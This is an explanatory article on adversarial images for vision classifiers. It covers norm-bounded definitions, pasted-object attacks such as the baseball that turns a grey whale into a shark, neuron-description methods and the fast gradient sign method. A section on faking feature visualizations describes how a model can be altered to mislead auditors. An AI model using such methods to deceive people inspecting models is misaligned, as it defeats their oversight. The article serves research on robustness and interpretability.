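# Adversarial Images: How Small Changes and Added Objects Fool Vision Models, and What They Reveal

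## Image classifiers and what counts as an adversarial image

An adversarial image is a picture designed to make a computer vision model mislabel it, although it would not mislead a person. Some contain a computed pattern too faint for people to notice. Others contain a conspicuous printed patch or a cut-out of an ordinary object. Some researchers study adversarial images because an attacker could use them against a real system, and others because the mistakes are evidence about what a model has learned.

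Most of the models discussed here are classifiers. A classifier gives an image a score for each label in a fixed list and outputs the label with the highest score. A standard classifier cannot output "none of these" or "a whale and a ball".

### From pixels to confidence

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that digital images often use only 8 bits for each number, so each is a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and treat the whole image as one list of numbers, x.

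The number of labels depends on the dataset. ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that made it the standard test. The competition uses 1,000 labels, none of them a subcategory of another, and each picture has one correct label. The 2012 edition had 1,431,167 annotated images. Classifiers commonly take these photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 input values. CIFAR-10 is much smaller. It has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values each) in ten mutually exclusive classes such as frog, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

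The classifier passes x through a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of learned weights W, adds learned constants b, and replaces negative results with zero: max(0, Wx + b). The resulting numbers, called the layer's activations, become the input to the next layer. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) maps what the activations respond to in InceptionV1, a network that won the 2014 ImageNet classification task. Early layers respond to textures and simple patterns, middle layers to things like eyes, leaves and water, and the final layers to patterns close to the labels themselves.

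The last layer gives one raw score per label, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into confidences p, which are positive and add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier with only three labels gives a photograph the logits 5 for "grey whale", 3 for "great white shark" and 1 for "baseball". The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, so the confidences are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Now suppose a change to the picture lowers the whale's logit by 1.5 and raises the shark's by 1.5. The confidences become about 26%, 72% and 2%. Confidences depend only on the differences between logits, and the dependence is exponential, so a modest shift in the logits can turn a confident right answer into a fairly confident wrong one. High confidence is therefore not much of a safeguard. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*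 (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) also reports that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks often give their answers 95% confidence or more.

To find such a change, an attacker with access to the network can use a gradient. The gradient of a score with respect to the image is a list with one entry per input value, and each entry gives the rate at which the score changes when that value rises slightly and the rest stay put. If the entry for one pixel's green value is 0.5, then raising that value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, work the gradient out for a small network with one hidden layer and a single output g between 0 and 1:

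$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(1-g)\sum_k w_k\,a_k(1-a_k)\,v_{ki}$$

Here v<sub>ki</sub> is the weight from input i to hidden unit k, a<sub>k</sub> is the unit's activation, and w<sub>k</sub> is its weight to the output. The sum adds up input i's effects on the output through each hidden unit. The factors g(1 − g) and a<sub>k</sub>(1 − a<sub>k</sub>) come from the S-shaped function this network uses in place of max(0, ·). They approach zero when the output or activation is near 0 or 1, so a very confident network of this type can have a very small gradient.

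The same calculation works for larger networks, though it has more terms. Backpropagation computes all 150,528 entries of the gradient in one pass, working layer by layer from the output back. Training also uses backpropagation, but it holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually −ln of the confidence in the correct label. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss, which rises from 0.14 to 1.34 in the whale example.

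### The norm-bounded definition

Write f(x) for the classifier's answer, c(x) for the correct answer, and δ for the perturbation, the list of amounts added to the pixel values. In the usual definition, x + δ is an adversarial example when

$$f(x)=c(x),\qquad c(x+\delta)=c(x),\qquad f(x+\delta)\neq c(x),\qquad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon .$$

An altered image is adversarial if the classifier labeled the original correctly, the correct label has not changed, the classifier now gives a wrong label, and the perturbation is no larger than a set limit ε.

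Many papers leave out the second condition and rely on the small budget to ensure it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) separates three definitions that this omission blurs. Suppose someone repaints a photograph of a cat until it shows a dog, and the classifier answers "dog". This is an adversarial example under the "prediction change" definition, because the answer changed, and under the "corrupted instance" definition, which compares the new answer with the original's label. It is not one under the "error region" definition, because "dog" is now correct. The three definitions agree whenever the classifier labels the original correctly and the budget is too small to alter what the picture shows, which is the main reason for keeping the budget small.

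The ℓ∞ size of δ is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Salvatore and colleagues describe an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 as the most common one for CIFAR-10. Under this limit, a stored red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and the same applies to green and blue. Every pixel can change at once, with each value moving up or down by as much as 8, or about 3% of the range.

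The two measures rank changes quite differently. These are some made-up changes to a 224 by 224 image with values from 0 to 1:

| Change | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.03 | 12.2 | 50,176 |
| A black square of 7 by 7 pixels turns white | 1 | 12.1 | 49 |
| A pasted object of 50 by 50 pixels shifts every value under it by 0.6 | 0.6 | 52 | 2,500 |

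A slight change to every pixel can have nearly the same ℓ2 size as a large change to one pixel. On a CIFAR-10 picture, moving every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of 1.74, about the same as turning one pixel from black to white.

Neither measure matches human eyesight very well. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a person would hardly notice if a whole image slid sideways by one pixel, yet for most images the change is large by any of these measures. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use both measures in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* but concede that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly. Still, a computer can check whether an image stays within a budget, and every laboratory can apply the budgets in the same way.

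Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which no δ within the budget produces a wrong answer. Researchers can't try every δ, so they estimate robust accuracy by running strong attacks and counting the images the classifier still labels correctly. A better attack can only lower that count. Salvatore and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% for one ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

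### The 2013 report

The norm-bounded definition comes from an experiment by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that gave adversarial examples their name. They tested the seemingly obvious assumption that a network that recognises a photograph will also recognise a copy with imperceptibly small changes. For each image, they searched for the smallest δ, measured by the ℓ2 norm, that would make the network give a wrong label of their choosing. They always found one close to the original. In their examples for AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the network labelled all the altered photographs "ostrich", though thealtered photographs had been chosen at random. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 steps.

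Random noise reduces accuracy far less than computed perturbations do. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the team added random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% right. Computed perturbations about one sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size, which is also why years of testing on ordinary photographs had not exposed the problem.

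More surprisingly, adversarial images made to fool one network could also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Images made to fool the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, not far above the roughly 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. When they scaled the perturbations up from about 0.06 to 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. Because the networks shared no training images, the perturbations could not have been exploiting a quirk of one training set. Szegedy and colleagues guessed, without claiming to have shown it, that adversarial images are so rare that random sampling almost never finds one, yet lie close to nearly every test image, much as rational numbers are spread along the number line.

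*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on adversarial inputs to work in 2004 on spam filters, which a spammer could beat by changing a few words while keeping the message readable. The 2013 paper showed that deep networks, by then the best image classifiers available, also failed under changes a person could not see.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A budget alone does not define an attack. One choice is whether any wrong answer will do. An untargeted attack succeeds when the label is wrong in any way, so on ImageNet it may do no more than swap one breed of dog for another. A targeted attack has to reach one chosen label, such as "ostrich". Carlini and Wagner treat the untargeted version as the easier problem, because an attacker can always aim at each wrong label in turn and keep whichever needs the smallest change. (Biggio and Roli call these "error-generic"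 and "error-specific" attacks, and use "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users.)

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the model's answers, or train a substitute network and hope that the results carry over, as they partly did on MNIST. Biggio and Roli add that even a black-box attacker always knows something, such as that an animal classifier was trained on pictures of animals. White-box tests are harsher, so they are more informative about the worst case.

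Adversarial images also differ in the kind of change made. A faint perturbation may change every pixel slightly, while a patch attack replaces one region with anything the attacker likes and leaves the rest alone. Gilmer and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker must preserve. Under the strictest rule, a person must be unable to tell the altered image from the original. The next rule allows any change that keeps the content, so a photograph of a given person must still clearly show that person. Looser rules let the attacker start from scratch, provided the result looks unsuspicious or contains some required content, and the loosest allows any input. The researchers looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to meet the strictest rule, and found no convincing example. Someone who crops a pirated boxing match to get it past a copyright filter, for instance,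 does not care if viewers notice the cropping. This is a serious objection to norm-bounded research as security work, but a weaker one to using tiny perturbations to study what networks respond to.

### Where a pasted baseball fits

Carter and colleagues pasted a small picture of a baseball onto a photograph labelled "grey whale", and InceptionV1 classified the image as "great white shark". This is not an adversarial example under the norm-bounded definition. The pasted object in the table above has a shift of 0.6, about nineteen times an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Raising the budget enough to include it would make the definition useless, because with ε at 0.5 or more an attacker can turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle, which has no correct label.

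Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, replace the budget with a human judge. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image x in the judge's domain for which f(x) ≠ o(x), where o(x) is the label the judge would give. This includes every norm-bounded example and many other images, so it catches failures that the narrower definition misses. Song and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, on 94.2% of test images, to withstand any ℓ∞ change up to 0.1. They generated new digits from scratch that the classifier got wrong, and human labellers confirmed 88.8% of them as the intended digit. The guarantee still held, because it covered only small changes to existing digits.

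The drawback is that people have to look at the pictures. Song and colleagues showed each image to five paid workers and took the majority vote. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a stricter rule for a public contest, under which an attack counts only if all the judges agree that the picture is unambiguously a bird, or that it is unambiguously a bicycle, and the model confidently gives the other answer.

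Taken literally, f(x) ≠ o(x) also covers every ordinary photograph that a classifier misclassifies. Gilmer and colleagues prefer to define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. The baseball meets this definition because Carter and colleagues chose it deliberately.

Researchers still disagree about which pictures the judge should accept. Song and colleagues had realistic images in mind, and a baseball floating in a corner of the sea is not very realistic. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) widens the domain to any image with a recognisable class, realistic or not, which suits the baseball better. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such images on people, lifts the norm limit but requires the change to be imperceptible, which excludes the baseball. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) requires only that the image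 stay faithful to the original's meaning. A broad definition is more useful for pasted objects, since nobody is trying to hide them.

ImageNet allows only one correct label per picture, and its labels include both "grey whale" and "baseball". A judge could defend either label for the doctored photograph, but "great white shark" is wrong in both cases.

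## How a baseball turns a grey whale into a great white shark

Carter and colleagues mapped what the hidden layers of InceptionV1 respond to. An odd entry on the map led them to guess that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale would push the network towards "great white shark". They then pasted one in, so the edited photograph tests a claim about the inside of the network. They did not find the baseball by trying out objects or optimising pixels. Theattack is fairly weak, but unlike most attacks it comes with an explanation of why it works.

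### Making the activation atlas

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means it applies the same units to every overlapping patch of an image. Each unit therefore outputs hundreds of activations per photograph. The activations of all the units in a layer at one patch form an activation vector. In the middle layers, this vector can be a list of 512 numbers, which people can't interpret.

Feature visualization turns such a vector into a picture. Like an attack, it uses gradients to change the pixels, but it starts from random noise and aims for the chosen activations. Without constraints, it tends to produce fine-grained patterns that are hard to interpret. A common remedy, described in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024), is to shift, scale or rotate the picture at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive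 these changes build up.

For the atlas, Carter and colleagues looked for pictures that maximise this score:

$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^{n}}=(h\cdot v)\,\cos^{n}(h,v)$$

Here v is the vector the picture is meant to depict and h is the vector the current picture produces. The dot product h · v can grow just because h gets longer, so the cosine factor adds a reward for pointing the same way as v. If h is twice as long as v but points 60 degrees away from it, the dot product is the same as for a perfect match. With n = 2, the score is a quarter of a perfect match's.

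The atlas applies this to a whole layer:

1. They ran a million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through the network and kept one activation vector from each, at a random position away from the edges.
2. They reduced the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
3. They drew a grid over the result and averaged the vectors in each cell.
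4. They made a feature visualization of each average.

The result is a sheet of small pictures, with similar ones side by side. In the sheet for layer mixed4c, roughly halfway through the network, the top left shows parts of animal heads. Further down, the pictures show fur, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, then beaches and water. Text and people are on the other side, and one area shows round fruit sorted mostly by colour.

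The units of a layer can combine in far too many ways to draw them all, so the atlas shows only combinations that occur in a sample of real photographs. It can't show combinations missing from that sample, and averaging can hide a feature if the grid cells are the wrong size. ImageNet presumably has very few photographs of whales next to baseballs, so the atlas could show the two separately, but a person had to think of combining them.

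### Linking activations to labels

A picture of what a vector responds to doesn't show what the network does with it. For that, Carter and colleagues computed an attribution, an estimate of how much an activation vector adds to the logit of a given label c:

$$A_c = h\cdot\nabla_h\,\text{logit}_c=\sum_k h_k\,\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}_c}{\partial h_k}$$

The gradient here is with respect to the activations, not the pixels. The attribution is the sum, over units, of each unit's activation times the rate at which the logit rises with that activation. If two units have activations 3 and 0.5, and the rates for "fireboat" are 0.2 and −1, the attribution is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

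This calculation assumes that the rate stays constant from zero to the current activation. For mixed5b, the last of these layers before the logits, this holds because the logits depend linearly on its activations. For earlier layers it is an approximation, and the result also depends on the rest of the photograph. The atlas therefore shows the average attribution over all the vectors in a cell. In very early layers, the attributions are so small that the top label is fairly arbitrary.

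The attributions show that different labels draw support from similar cells. At mixed4d, a little after mixed4c, the main cells supporting "fireboat" depict windows, cranes and water. The cell with windows supports "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", and cells that depict only water support "starfish" and "stingray". This sharing works well on ordinary photographs, where a fireboat's windows appear with water and a streetcar's appear with buildings. But it also means that adding a single element to a picture can increase support for a wrong label.

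### What the shark and the whale do not share

To find useful ingredients, Carter and colleagues compared the attributions for two related labels. They positioned each group of activations horizontally by the difference between its attributions to the two labels, so groups far to one side support one label much more than the other. They used t-SNE, another algorithm for flattening data, to put similar activations near each other vertically.

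The researchers began with "snorkel" and "scuba diver". The pictures associated with "snorkel" showed clear tubes and some bird-like shapes. Those associated with "scuba diver" showed shark-like shapes and something round, shiny and metallic, which also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to detect air tanks. When the researchers pasted an object resembling the metallic picture onto a photograph of a snorkeller, the scores moved towards "scuba diver".

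The comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark" also revealed an odd detector on the shark side, which seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. Its attributions at layer mixed5b pointed to all sorts of balls, with "baseball" first. This led the researchers to paste a baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, which changed the label to "great white shark". When they enlarged the ball, the label changed to "baseball".

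Carter and colleagues call these multi-use features: detectors that respond to very different things that happen to look alike.

### A toy version of the whale photograph

An invented example with three labels makes it easier to see why the shark wins only for a while. Let s be the activation of the stitching-and-teeth feature, and suppose that the logits are:

$$z_{\text{whale}}=10,\qquad z_{\text{shark}}=8+1.5s,\qquad z_{\text{baseball}}=4s$$

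Before the baseball is added, the model scores "great white shark" just below "grey whale" because the sea and a large grey body are evidence for both. Nothing in the original image is evidence for "baseball", but adding stitching raises that label's score the most.

| s | Whale logit | Shark logit | Baseball logit | Top label and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no ball) | 10 | 8 | 0 | Whale, 88% |
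| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 4 | Whale, 62% |
| 2 (small ball) | 10 | 11 | 8 | Shark, 71% |
| 3 | 10 | 12.5 | 12 | Shark, 59% |
| 4 (large ball) | 10 | 14 | 16 | Baseball, 88% |

The network's top label changes from grey whale to great white shark at s = 1.33, and from great white shark to baseball at s = 3.2. Between those values, the label fits neither object in the picture. This matches the reported effect of enlarging the ball.

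The toy model also reproduces the odd labelling in the atlas. At s = 2, the feature's attribution is 3 for the shark, 8 for the baseball and 0 for the whale. Its top label is "baseball", but it counts towards the shark in a comparison of whale and shark. A search limited to activations whose strongest attribution is to "great white shark" would have missed it, so Carter and colleagues selected activations by the size of their contribution instead.

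The baseball can turn the whale into a shark only if the shark's logit starts above 6.25. If it started at 5 instead of 8, the baseball would pass the whale at s = 2.5, well before the shark could, and no size of ball would produce the label "shark". This may be why pasted objects work best between similar labels. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) notes that pattern both in earlier work and in its own results. Unlike the ball in this toy model, a real ball also covers part of the photograph, which can lower the whale's logit, and its round white outline presumably raises the logit for "baseball".

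### How often the patches work

Fooling a network on one whale photograph is weak evidence, because almost any patch will work on some photograph. So Carter and colleagues took ten patches for each of their three cases and tried them on 1,000 ImageNet training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about 2 in 5 images. When they also chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size, the rate rose to about 1 in 2.

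The higher figure fairly measures what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker can try several positions and keep the best. But extra attempts raise any success rate, so the figure is less useful for measuring how strongly stitching influences the shark label.

They also compared each patch with one of random noise, which should work equally well if the patch works simply by hiding the whale. This is a sensible control, but noise doesn't look like an object, so it can't rule out that any sharp, colourful thing in the sea would make the shark label more likely. An orange or a teapot of the same size would have been a stricter comparison.

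The results have other limits, most of which Carter and colleagues point out. They tested only one network. They chose the examples, and many pairs of labels yield no such patch. For many of the odd-looking pictures in the atlas, pasting the matching object into an image has little or no effect. Patches that an optimiser designs pixel by pixel are far more reliable. Carter and colleagues add that a different approach would probably be better for finding such objects systematically, but they defend the atlas on the grounds that it revealed these patches before anyone knew to look for them.

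### Noodles and woks

The remaining case has a different cause. When Carter and colleagues compared "frying pan" with "wok", the wok side of the chart included something like noodles, with a strong attribution to "carbonara". Adding a patch of noodles to a photograph of a frying pan moved the label towards "wok", but this patch was less effective than the others. That was predictable because the noodles sat nearer the middle of the chart.

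The noodle detector correctly responds to the noodles in the doctored picture. The researchers suspect that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans, so noodles became evidence for a wok. They did not count the photographs, so this is a guess, though a very plausible one.

The two causes call for different repairs. More photographs of noodles in frying pans should weaken the link between noodles and woks. More photographs of whales would not obviously separate stitching from gums, because the network's mistake is to use one detector for both. It would need separate detectors, or some other feature that cancels the error when there is a ball in view. (Why a network would let one feature do several jobs is a question about superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions.)

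The distinction is not perfectly sharp. A network can confuse stitching with a shark's mouth partly because the confusion seldom causes errors on its training photographs. If baseballs often appeared beside whales in those photographs, training would teach the network to tell stitching and shark mouths apart. In that sense, a multi-use feature also results from what the dataset leaves out.

### Finding the same weakness neuron by neuron

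The atlas depends on somebody spotting the odd picture. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for a formula instead. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, which they used to classify scenes such as "corridor" and "swimming hole". They compared each neuron with images in which people had marked the pixels that show water, a bed, a house and so on, with 1,105 concepts in all.

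For each neuron, Mu and Andreas marked the image locations where its activation was in the top 0.5%, then looked for the concept that best matched those locations. A concept's score is the number of pixels its area shares with the marked area, divided by the number in either area. If a neuron is active on 100 pixels, "water" covers 300, and they share 50, the score is 50/350, or about 0.14. Earlier work had stopped at the best single concept, but Mu and Andreas combined up to ten concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They built the formulas one concept at a time and kept the ten best formulas at each stage.

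The longer formulas often changed what a neuron appeared to detect. The best single concept for one neuron was "bullring", but the neuron responded to sports grounds in general, except football fields. Another responded to "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Across all the neurons, the average score rose from 0.059 to 0.099. This is a large relative gain, but a typical formula still matches its neuron rather loosely.

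Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 40 of them (31%) responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Another 28 responded to things that look alike but are little related in meaning. The formula for one of these was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", all of which have vertical rails. This is the closest match to the baseball stitching. By this count, an attacker might be able to exploit about half of the sampled neurons.

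This layer feeds the final scores directly, so the weight between a neuron and a label shows how much the neuron contributes to that label's score. To build an attack, Mu and Andreas picked a label, found the neurons with the largest weights, and read their formulas for concepts unrelated to the label. One neuron with a large weight for "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a corridor, the network classified the image as "clean room". Adding a cradle to a street produced "fire escape", and adding washing machines to a forest path produced "viaduct".

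They also varied the size and position of the pasted objects. If the object was too small, the label usually didn't change. The igloo worked in most positions, but the cradle was much less reliable.

Some of the changes also fooled AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, three other networks trained on the same scenes. Turning the water in a swimming hole blue changed the answer to "grotto" in many of them, which Mu and Andreas took as a sign of bias in the training photographs. The igloo change did not fool the other networks, so they attributed it to a quirk of the original one. This comparison is a useful but rough test, because several networks could easily learn the same multi-use feature independently if two things look enough alike.

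Formulas can use only the concepts that somebody has annotated, and nobody had annotated "vertical rails". Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, trained a model called MILAN to describe neurons in ordinary English. They collected the 15 images that most activated each of about 20,000 neurons, highlighted the active regions, and asked three people per neuron what the regions had in common. MILAN then learned to choose the description d with the highest value of

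$$\log p(d\mid E)-0.2\,\log p(d)$$

where E is the set of highlighted regions. The first term favours descriptions that a person would give for these regions. The second lowers the score of descriptions that people would give for almost any neuron, which keeps the model from answering "objects" every time.

To find candidates for attack, the team looked for neuron descriptions that combined words with very different meanings. One neuron in an ImageNet classifier responded to "animals and vehicles" and strongly influenced predictions of "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When the team pasted a military vehicle onto an unrelated photograph, the network classified the image as "amphibian".

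In the ImageNet list, "amphibian" means an amphibious vehicle, although Hernandez and colleagues present this example as a vehicle turning into an animal. Frogs and salamanders have their own labels, and the list has no broader category that includes them. This makes the example weaker, since calling a military vehicle an amphibious one is a much smaller mistake than calling a whale a shark. The evidence is also thin, because Hernandez and colleagues made these attacks for only three photographs.

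In their other, more informative experiment, they switched off neurons in a ResNet-18, starting with those whose descriptions contained the most dissimilar words. Accuracy fell much less than when they switched off neurons at random. If MILAN's descriptions are right, the network depends less on neurons that respond to several unrelated things than on the rest, even though those neurons can be enough to change how it classifies a particular photograph.

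Both methods look only at a neuron's strongest responses. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) argues that such descriptions are incomplete and extends the formulas to several ranges of activation. A pasted object can change a close decision without driving a neuron to its maximum, so an object that causes only a moderate response could work in an attack without appearing in the description.

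### Tests on other networks

The 2019 experiment used InceptionV1, a network from 2014. Casper and colleagues came closest to repeating it. They used an automatic search to try to reproduce the three attacks from the atlas on a different ImageNet classifier, ResNet18, and found natural patches that worked for all three. Across the nine earlier attacks they tried to reproduce, the objects they found mostly resembled the original ones. These results make it unlikely that the confusions were peculiar to InceptionV1, but they don't show that the same baseball would fool both networks, because the search chose new patches for ResNet18.

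*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) applied the idea to CLIP, a newer kind of model that learns from images and their captions. CLIP can classify a photograph by choosing the label whose text best matches it. Its neurons are harder to study because they have almost no direct effect on the output and many of them respond to the same concept. The researchers therefore traced each neuron's effect through the later attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image.

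Gandelsman and colleagues found that a neuron has a significant effect of this kind on fewer than 2% of images, and that the effect points in roughly one direction in the space that CLIP uses for both images and text. This let them describe the direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases. For one neuron, the phrases included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. They used such combinations to generate whole pictures containing concepts tied to a wrong label, and the pictures fooled CLIP at what they call a significant rate.

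This extends the baseball attack but doesn't replicate it, because the changes are part of a generated scene, not a cut-out pasted onto a real photograph. ResNet18 and CLIP are also much weaker than the strongest models of 2026. The results suggest that multi-use features are common, but they don't measure how often a pasted ball would mislead a current system.

### Can the feature pictures be trusted?

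The baseball explanation begins with people looking at a synthetic picture and deciding that it shows stitching and gums. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives good reasons for caution about such judgements, and much of that work was on InceptionV1 itself.

Geirhos and colleagues first faked the feature visualizations by adding a small circuit to the network. The circuit contains a classifier that distinguishes photographs from visualizations with 99.49% accuracy. When the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the activation of, say, the feather unit. When the input is a visualization in progress, it passes on the activation of a doughnut unit instead. Visualizing the altered unit therefore produces a doughnut, although the unit still detects feathers in photographs. The researchers did this to the entire last layer and could even make units display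 the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their test of the unmodified network is more relevant here, because nobody suspects that the InceptionV1 in the atlas was rigged. They visualized the units for individual labels, fed the pictures back in, and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs. In the first two-thirds of the network, the activations from a label's visualization resembled those from photographs of that label about as little as they resembled those from photographs of anything else. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network can therefore give a visualization the right label while processing it differently from photographs.

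Feature visualization also has a mathematical limitation. It shows roughly where a unit's response is highest, but we can infer little about a function's other values from its peak. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing which images produce a unit's highest and lowest responses doesn't guarantee that we can predict even whether a new image's response will be closer to the highest or the lowest.

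These problems affect the atlas less than they would a picture of a single unit, because its activation vectors and attributions come from photographs and only its small pictures are synthetic. More importantly, the final test didn't use the synthetic pictures. Carter and colleagues pasted a photograph of a ball onto a photograph of a whale and the label changed, and that result holds whether or not the atlas drew the feature faithfully. This is close to what Geirhos and colleagues recommend, which is to use feature visualizations to suggest hypotheses and then confirm them by other means.

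The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the attack. The pasted ball shows that something about baseballs favours "great white shark". The claim that the stitching is responsible, because it resembles teeth and gums, still rests mostly on judgement by eye. A more direct test would measure the same feature on real photographs of open-mouthed sharks and on baseballs with the stitching painted out.

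Deliberate fakery matters more when an outside auditor inspects somebody else's model. An added circuit is fairly easy to spot in the architecture, but Bareeva and colleagues showed that it is unnecessary. They retrained a model so that, in the region between the usual random starting point and a chosen fake picture, the feature's response becomes a smooth hill with the fake at its summit:

$$\phi(q)=-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|q_{\text{fake}}-q\|^2+C$$

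Here q is the picture in progress, and γ and C are constants. The gradient of this function points directly toward the fake. With plain gradient ascent and a step size of η, each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηγ. If that factor is 0.9, less than 1% of the distance remains after 50 steps. Ordinary photographs lie elsewhere, so a second part of the training objective can keep the model's responses to them nearly unchanged.

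In one demonstration, Bareeva and colleagues built a weapon detector on top of CLIP and trained it to treat assault rifles as harmless. A visualization of the rifle feature would have revealed this, but they manipulated the visualization to show a penguin instead. The feature still detected rifles perfectly, and the detector still recognised 98% of other weapons.

As a defence, they suggest checking which real photographs activate a feature most. No penguins appeared among the top 100 for the rifle feature, and most of the 100 were the same as before the manipulation. This check would catch the trick, but Geirhos and colleagues warn that a determined developer can also manipulate which photographs rank highest.

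## Computing changes too small to see

The baseball attack depended on someone noticing an odd picture in the atlas. But an attacker with the network's weights can compute a faint perturbation for almost any photograph within minutes, without knowing what the network has learned, because the gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel. An attacker without the weights needs a substitute for the gradient, which usually means making thousands of queries or accepting a less reliable attack.

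### From a linear score to the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues start with a model much simpler than a network. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is w · x. A perturbation changes the score by

$$w\cdot(x+\delta)-w\cdot x=\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i$$

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δ<sub>i</sub> can be anything from −ε to ε. The terms don't affect one another, so the attacker can choose each δ<sub>i</sub> separately. To raise the score most, the attacker raises each input with a positive weight by ε and lowers each input with a negative weight by ε. Each change adds ε|w<sub>i</sub>| to the score. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε sign(w), and it raises the score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight.

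A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. Changing one input by ε moves the score by only about 0.00004, but changing every input so that all the effects push the score the same way moves it by about 5.9. If the model had 95% confidence in the right label and 5% in a single rival, moving the gap between their logits by 5.9 would reverse those figures.

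Suppose the attacker picks the signs at random. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change in the score is εm√n, or about 0.015. Only about one random pattern in 30,000 would raise the score by more than 0.06. For random noise to have a typical effect of 5.9, each value would have to move by 388 steps, but only 255 are available. This is why a classifier can still work under heavy random noise but fail when someone adds a pattern too faint to see.

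Goodfellow and colleagues stress that the effect grows with the number of inputs, n. That assumes the weights stay the same size, which they may not. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples n. If training then shrinks the weights to a quarter of their size, the aligned perturbation has the same effect as before, but the effect of random noise halves. Computed signs have √n times the effect of random ones whatever the size of the weights, so this comparison is the stronger part of the argument.

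A deep network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss J behaves almost as if it were:

$$J(x+\delta)\approx J(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x J$$

The gradient takes the place of the weights, and the same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

The method needs one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the perturbation instead of adding it.

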